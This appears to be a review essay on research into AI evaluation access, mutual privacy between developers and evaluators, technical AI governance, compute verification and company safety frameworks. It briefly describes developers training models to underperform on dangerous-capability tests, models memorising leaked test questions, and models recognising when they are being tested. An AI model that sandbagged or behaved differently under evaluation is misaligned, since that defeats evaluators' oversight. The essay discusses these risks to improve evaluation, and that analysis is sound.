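All these papers worried about the company's secrets. In March 2025 Bucknall led a paper arguing that evaluators have secrets too. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation of proprietary AI systems*, defended two claims: external evaluation works only if it protects both sides, and existing methods fail to do this, above all for the evaluator. (Bucknall's address on the paper is Oxford's engineering department, so he had probably started his doctorate by then.)

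The company has competitive and legal reasons for secrecy. The weights of a leading model alone cost tens of millions of dollars to produce. But evaluators need some of what the company hides, including information about the training data. For example, GPT-4's ability to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams, looked impressive, but less so to anyone who knew that the training data might contain many similar drawings of animals.

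Evaluators need to hide their test questions so that models can't be trained on them. Questions about cybersecurity or weapons could also be dangerous if they leaked. The scoring method may need to stay secret too. Volkswagen programmed its cars to recognise the official emissions test and run more cleanly during it, which would have been harder if it had known less about the procedure. An AI developer wouldn't need software to detect a test, since it usually knows when one is taking place and runs the model itself.

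The authors put the problem in set notation. Let P be what a party wants to keep private and R what it requires from the other, with M for the model's owner and E for the evaluator. There is a mutual privacy problem when

P(M) ∩ R(E) ≠ ∅ and P(E) ∩ R(M) ≠ ∅,

that is, when each side needs something that the other wants to hide. The first half is easy to see. The second is less direct, because the company doesn't need the test questions as such. It needs assurance that the evaluator is following the agreed rules and handling secrets safely, and the easiest way to get that is to watch everything the evaluator types. So a way of checking the evaluator's conduct without reading the questions would remove much of the conflict.

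A small example shows what is at stake. An evaluator has 200 private questions on dangerous combinations of medicines, and a medical chatbot must get 90% right to pass. The first version gets 140 right, or 70%. The questions went through the company's servers, and some of them end up in the training data for the next version, by accident or otherwise. If the new model has memorised a share m of the questions and its real accuracy on unseen ones is a, its expected score is

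m + (1 − m)a.

If the model is no better than before but has memorised half the questions, it will score about 85%. If it has memorised two-thirds, it will score about 90% and pass. A model that has memorised nothing but has a real accuracy of 85% would also score 85%, so the evaluator can't tell whether a model has improved or has memorised questions. Only the company can find out what share of the questions the model has memorised, and it has a reason not to check. In a test for dangerous capabilities, the company would prefer a low score and could get one by training the model to do badly on the questions it had seen.

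The paper's argument rests on incentives and the Volkswagen comparison, not on a documented case of an AI developer doing this on purpose. An accidental leak makes the score just as unreliable, so evaluators face the problem even when developers act in good faith.

#### Existing arrangements and possible remedies

Evaluators usually reach a private model through the company's own API, so the company can record every question. Some companies promise certain customers that they will keep no data, but Bucknall, Trager and Osborne didn't know whether evaluators get such terms, or how anyone could verify them. Because of this risk, the creators of ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, ran OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private one. Evaluators also have little power to ask for better terms, because testing is voluntary and a company can withdraw. Bucknall,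 Trager and Osborne warned that a badly written law could reverse this imbalance and put the models' security at risk.

Proposed improvements also failed to protect the auditor's tests from the company. In one scheme the company must read and approve all the auditor's code. Two others use zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing the data behind it, but assume that the company can see the whole audit. The paper made the same criticism of the safeguards proposed by Casper and colleagues, which keep the model on the company's servers and so expose the tests. Bucknall had helped write that part of the Casper paper.

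They considered three remedies:

- A neutral intermediary could see both sides' secrets and tell each only what it needs to know. This requires no new technology, but companies would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to trust the intermediary.
- Cryptography might one day prove that a company isn't recording an evaluator's questions. The authors knew of no existing work on this.
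- Secure enclaves are sealed areas of a chip that protect data even from the machine's operator. A demonstration had used them to protect both parties, but it could run only benchmarks and it revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator.

The intermediary looks like the most practical option for now, since the other two need research that may take years. The authors also suggested smaller steps that companies could take sooner. A company could give each version of a model an arbitrary identifier, so evaluators could check that the public was getting the version they had tested. It could also give evaluators the output probabilities requested in the white paper, under a contract forbidding them to use the numbers to work out the model's design.

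#### Two objections

Secret tests may be flawed, and outsiders can't check them. The authors found this objection compelling and suggested that an official body could accredit evaluators, or that evaluators could publish more about tests on less sensitive subjects. Accreditation is only a partial solution, because a competent evaluator can still write a faulty test. Publishing old questions after replacing them would let others look for mistakes.

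Companies also know their models best, and could help if they saw what the evaluator was doing. After the organisation now called METR audited one of its models, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known their approach. Bucknall and his co-authors replied that companies could give evaluators more information instead of watching them. Evaluators might then waste time rediscovering what the company already knew, but the authors thought independence could justify that. This seems reasonable for a final test on which a release depends, but less convincing for early testing, when finding problems matters more than producing a score that others can trust.

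### Proposals in 2026

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI tells companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but doesn't define "appropriate". Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) tried to fill this gap by proposing three levels of access in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Casper is a co-author, and the authors thank Bucknall for comments.

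| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including versions without safeguards | Minimal | Minor updates or low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box, including fine-tuning and token probabilities | Substantial | Large gains in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | Releases that depend on the test results |

The scheme builds on the 2023 white paper and the 2024 audit paper, but it counts fine-tuning on an evaluator's own data as grey-box access, which the audit paper had counted as white-box. It also makes time a separate part of access. The EU code treats 20 working days as enough for most evaluations, but two outside evaluators got less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. ASPIRE had asked for at least six months. Charnock and colleagues thought that companies could offer AL2 now. They also noted that no outside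 evaluator had yet tried white-box methods on a closed model, so the 2024 paper's central recommendation remained untested on such models.

In May 2026 the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, adopted the same three levels. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) drew on three workshops and the views of 39 experts, with support from Google. Trager was among the participants. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert used a matrix to rate how much each type of access adds to risks such as theft of the model or tampering with it. They found some risk even in black-box access and the most in permission to change a model's internals. Like Bucknall and his co-authors in 2024, they wanted controls suited to the type of access and its purpose rather than a blanket restriction.

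Both proposals pay less attention to the evaluator's privacy than Bucknall's work does. Charnock and colleagues cite the mutual-privacy paper only for its points about training data and token probabilities, and they mainly consider risks to the company. Hurel and colleagues cite his earlier papers on access but not that one. To prevent model theft, they recommend that companies and evaluators log and review evaluation sessions, and that developers review the pattern of queries. These are sensible precautions against a dishonest evaluator, but a full log would also contain the test questions. A neutral intermediary could keep the logs and report only suspicious activity, which would give the company much of the same protection without showing it the test.

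## Technical work in support of AI governance

To enforce a rule on AI, a regulator needs access, but someone also has to decide what to measure, find a way to measure it and check whether the company's own figures are true. Bucknall worked on this wider problem with Anka Reuel in 2024, first in a position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and then in a long catalogue of unsolved problems.

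In the ICML paper, Reuel and colleagues argued that governments need technical research because they have written or proposed rules that existing tools can't enforce. They also argued that governments need more technical staff to choose workable rules and judge what companies tell them. They found gaps between policy and tools in four areas: data, compute (the processing power used to train and run AI), models, and the models' outputs.

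The EU's AI Act contains several rules that are technically difficult to follow or enforce. Training data for high-risk systems should be free of errors as far as possible, but nobody can check billions of documents by hand. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties, but outsiders have no established way to confirm the total. Developers of such models must evaluate them by standardised methods, though researchers still disagree about which tests are reliable. AI-generated content must carry a machine-readable mark, which users can often remove.

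A gap like this can be deliberate, because lawmakers sometimes require what an industry can't yet do so that it will invent a way to do it. But that only works if someone can tell whether the industry has succeeded, and for much of AI nobody can. Comparing policy documents with the available tools provides good evidence that governments need research. It supports the call for more technical staff less directly, since a government could also pay outside experts.

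### The open-problems paper

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel and Bucknall, 2024) turned these gaps into a research agenda. Reuel and Bucknall contributed equally and randomised the order of their names. More than 30 experts took part, according to the think tank interface, but only Reuel and Bucknall endorse every part of the paper, so it is good evidence of how Bucknall sees the field. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it in April 2025.

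They define technical AI governance as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI". In a talk given shortly before the paper's release, Bucknall (2024) described three ways in which such work can help:

- It can identify a need for government action. Tests might show, for example, that new models can break into company networks.
- It can inform a choice between policies. A government that wants to regulate those models could set a limit on training compute or on test scores, and would need to know which predicts danger better.
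- It can enhance the government's ability to carry out its choice. If it chooses compute, it needs a way to check how much a company used.

Technical governance overlaps with technical safety research, which tries to make AI systems safer. Training a model to refuse requests for help with weapons is safety research, while finding a way for a regulator to confirm that a company has done so is technical governance. Evaluations belong to both. Policy analysis deals with questions such as whether a limit's benefits outweigh its drawbacks and who should enforce it. Technical governance can't settle those questions, but it can show that a proposed limit is impossible to measure.

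The paper sorts its problems by what people need to be able to do ("capacities") and what they need to do it to ("targets"). Four of the capacities apply to all four targets, and the table has one example of each of these 16 combinations.

| | Data | Compute | Models and algorithms | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Finding harmful material in huge datasets | Telling what kind of work a group of chips is doing | Making evaluations reliable | Measuring effects on users and society |
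| Access | Letting outsiders study data without exposing private details | Giving academics enough computing power | Letting auditors examine closed models | Letting researchers study records of use |
| Verification | Confirming that a model was trained on a given dataset | Confirming where chips are and what they ran | Confirming that a model has a claimed property | Identifying AI-generated content |
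| Security | Stopping people from extracting training data | Making chips hard to tamper with | Preventing theft of weights | Detecting attacks on a system in use |

Assessment and verification are easy to confuse. Assessment includes finding out what data a company used to train a model, whereas in verification the company names a dataset and the regulator only has to confirm or refute the claim. The regulator may be able to do this without learning anything else about the data.

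The other two capacities apply to all the targets. Operationalisation means turning a goal such as "models should be safe" into requirements an engineer could follow. Ecosystem monitoring means tracking how AI, its uses and its risks are changing.

The agenda is broad and has no suggested starting point. Reuel and Bucknall call it an incomplete catalogue, meant as a resource for technical researchers and research funders, and the list of gaps in the ICML paper is also explicitly not a ranking. This is reasonable for researchers, who can look for a problem that suits their skills, but less helpful to a funder who can pay for only three projects. The grid also doesn't show that some problems depend on others. For example, verifying that a model passed an evaluation is of little value if the evaluation is unreliable, but the grid puts these problems in separate boxes.

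### Verifying how much compute a company used

The compute used to train a model is

C = N × r × t,

where N is the number of chips, r is the number of useful operations each chip does per second and t is the training time in seconds. Suppose a company uses 10,000 chips for 30 days, and each does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Thirty days is 2,592,000 seconds, so

C = 10,000 × (4 × 10^14) × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10^25.

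The model exceeds the AI Act's threshold by less than 4%. If the company reports 9,600 chips instead of 10,000, the total falls to about 0.995 × 10^25, below the threshold. Reporting 28 days instead of 30 would also bring it below. So would understating all three quantities by 1.5% each, and an inspector might attribute errors that small to rounding.

The number of chips is probably the easiest to check, since an inspector can count them, though the company may have more in another building or country. Electricity records would give a rough idea of when the chips were running. The rate is harder to check, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. If each chip in the example can do at most 10^15 operations a second, the company is getting 40% of that. An inspector who knows only the number of chips, their type and the dates can work out an upper limit of about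 2.6 × 10^25 operations, but the true figure could be above or below the threshold. If a company ran the chips for only 11 days, the inspector could conclude that it stayed below the threshold, since even at full speed they would do about 0.95 × 10^25 operations.

The inspector also has to know what the chips were doing. The company could claim that it used them to answer customers' questions for ten of the 30 days, which would leave only 0.69 × 10^25 operations for training. Or it could split the training into several runs and report them as separate models, although the Act counts the cumulative total.

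Even a perfect measurement would show only how much compute went into the model, not how dangerous it is. In October 2025, Bengio and colleagues reported that many of the biggest recent gains in capability had come from techniques applied after initial training, and that models also did better when they used more compute to answer each question. The Act's total excludes the compute used to answer users. A regulator could therefore enforce the threshold strictly and still miss a dangerous model, and the inspections could make the rule look more protective than it is.

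Bucknall anticipated part of this objection. In the 2024 talk he said that he and his co-authors were not advocating "techno-solutionism", the belief that technology can solve social and political problems by itself, and that they saw technical governance as "merely one component" of a wider set of measures. The paper also warns that some of the tools are dual-use. A chip that reports what it is running could help a regulator, but it could also help a government spy on its citizens. These caveats clarify the paper's aims, but they can't stop a government from using good tools to prop up a weak rule. A better reply is that the same kind of research can show that a rule is weak, as it does here.

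### Cooperation between geopolitical rivals

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) examines the kinds of research that rivals such as the US and China could do together without much danger to either. Bucknall and Saad Siddiqui of the Safe AI Forum contributed equally to the paper, which has 22 authors, including Reuel. They presented it at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency.

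Bucknall and his co-authors looked for areas of AI safety in which a country could share something useful with a rival while giving away little of importance. Rivals have cooperated on dangerous technology in this way before. In the early 1960s, the US gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. Both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about the weapons.

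They considered four risks. Joint research could make the most capable AI systems even more capable, which a country might not want if others shared the gain. It could help a rival catch up. It could reveal other national secrets, such as the weaknesses of a country's power grid. And it could give a rival a chance to commit sabotage.

Verification research did well against these risks, because confirming a claim about a system usually doesn't improve the system. Both sides can also agree in advance on what the method will reveal. The authors compared this with the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. The main dangers are that inspectors in a data centre might learn about its security, and that a rival might hide a flaw in the method and later use it to fake compliance. Developing the method in public and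 paying people to find flaws would reduce the second danger. The authors described secure hardware methods for verifying compute as "nascent" and suggested spot checks of chip shipments as a backup.

Shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, also looked suitable, since they mostly record what both sides already know. But countries and companies often use standard-setting to promote their own interests, sometimes at the expense of the science.

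The paper argues that evaluations and shared infrastructure would be harder. Evaluators try to find the limits of what a model can do, and the techniques they use may also improve it. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" improved its results in tests, and developers later built the instruction into some of their products. A test of cyberattack skills could also reveal what a government knows about such attacks. A computing cluster built for safety research could also be used to train a dangerous model.

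These are differences of degree. The paper notes that rivals could safely work together on tests for false or biased content, and that some work on verification would require sensitive knowledge of chips. The specific project seems to matter more than which of the four areas it falls in. The paper leaves the benefits of cooperation for later research, so it shows where cooperation would be less risky but not where it would do the most good.

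Work on protocols has since progressed mainly among countries that already cooperate. In 2026, an international network of government AI institutes completed its first guidance on best practice, according to the UK AI Security Institute (2026). The network includes the US but not China. The paper's example of rivals working together was the 2024 interim version of the International AI Safety Report, which it described as a joint effort by 30 countries, including the US and China. The 2026 edition lists China but not the US among the countries that nominated advisers, although many of the report's writers and senior advisers work at American universities.

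### Company safety frameworks

Most leading AI companies now publish a safety framework, a document describing how they will manage severe risks from their models. A typical rule sets a threshold and the company's response if a model crosses it. For example, a company might decide not to release a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen until it has added certain safeguards. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, many developers promised to publish such a framework.

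*Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, 2025) summarises what companies, governments and researchers think about how to write a safety framework. It divides a framework into three parts. Risk identification and assessment covers what could go wrong and how the company would notice. Risk mitigation covers what the company would do about it, and governance covers who makes the decisions and who checks them. This turns a promise to manage risk into procedures, which is operationalisation in the sense of the open-problems paper. Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson presented their work as an overview and a starting point, so a company that follows all the practices hasn't necessarily shown that its models are safe.

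Bengio and colleagues reported in November 2025 that the number of companies with a frontier safety framework had more than doubled that year, to at least 12. The frameworks vary a good deal. METR's comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that NVIDIA and Cohere emphasise risks in particular areas of use as well as catastrophes, while xAI and Magic rely more than most on numerical test scores. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades such frameworks on 65 criteria.

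Bucknall and 22 co-authors compared five companies' safety frameworks with international standards for risk management in the memo *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025). They found that the frameworks often failed to define risk, justify their thresholds or explain how a test result translates into the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, if a model scores 60% on a test of laboratory skills and the company's threshold is 70%, the framework may require no extra safeguards. But without a link between the score and the chance of an attack, nobody outside the company can tell whether 70% is a sensible threshold.

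The standards, by contrast, have been refined over decades in other industries, but they are abstract, and the International Organization for Standardization reviews its own only every five years. The memo also found that the companies' frameworks included some useful measures that the general standards rarely mention, such as testing by outsiders. It recommended combining the frameworks with the standards.

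Credibility is a bigger worry with these frameworks than with compute thresholds, because the frameworks are voluntary in most places and each company chooses its own limits. A well-written framework could reassure the public even if its limits were far too loose. The memo's proposals would help by making companies explain their thresholds, which would give critics something to dispute, but they wouldn't force companies to choose better ones. A few jurisdictions, including California with SB 53, have begun to make some of these practices compulsory.

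### The International AI Safety Report and progress since 2024

Bucknall was not an author of the first full International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, but he helped write the updates published that October and November. Yoshua Bengio, the report's chair, explained in the first update that the field was "moving too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace". Bucknall led a chapter of the 2026 edition, but the list of contributors doesn't show which one. The report makes no policy recommendations and doesn't necessarily represent the views of any one writer, so it is weak evidence of what Bucknall thinks.

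*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the January 2025 report, criticised the report's section on reducing risk for concentrating on technical methods. It acknowledged that the report also discussed competitive pressure and how much more companies know about their systems than governments do. Bucknall had tried to pre-empt a similar criticism in his 2024 talk. The 2026 edition of the report partly addresses the criticism, with sections on institutional problems and on how society can withstand harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

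The updates and the 2026 edition also suggest that reliable evaluation, one of the problems that Reuel and Bucknall listed, has become harder. The October 2025 update described an analysis of SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test, in which models reproduced up to 35% of the problems' text word for word, compared with 18% for similar tasks from other tests. This suggests that the models had seen the problems in training. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that models could tell a test from real use more often than before, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. Bucknall has recommended hiding test questions, which helps with memorisation but does not stop a model from recognising that it is being tested.

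There has been more progress on identifying AI-generated content. The November 2025 update reported new tools for watermarking, which hides a signal in a model's output, but added that people could remove or forge the signal with fairly simple changes. Watermarking therefore won't catch a determined fraudster, but it may be good enough for measuring how much AI-generated text is online, since most people won't bother to remove the signal.

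Researchers have also tried to make models with public weights harder to misuse, which would weaken the case against publishing them. One approach is to make a trained model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but the November update cited research that reversed this by fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data looked more robust. In October 2026, however, the UK AI Security Institute reported that this filtering was effective and selective in open models that work with proteins, but would not necessarily survive fine-tuning. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper et al., 2026) lists 16 unsolved problems for open models alone and still calls the field "nascent".
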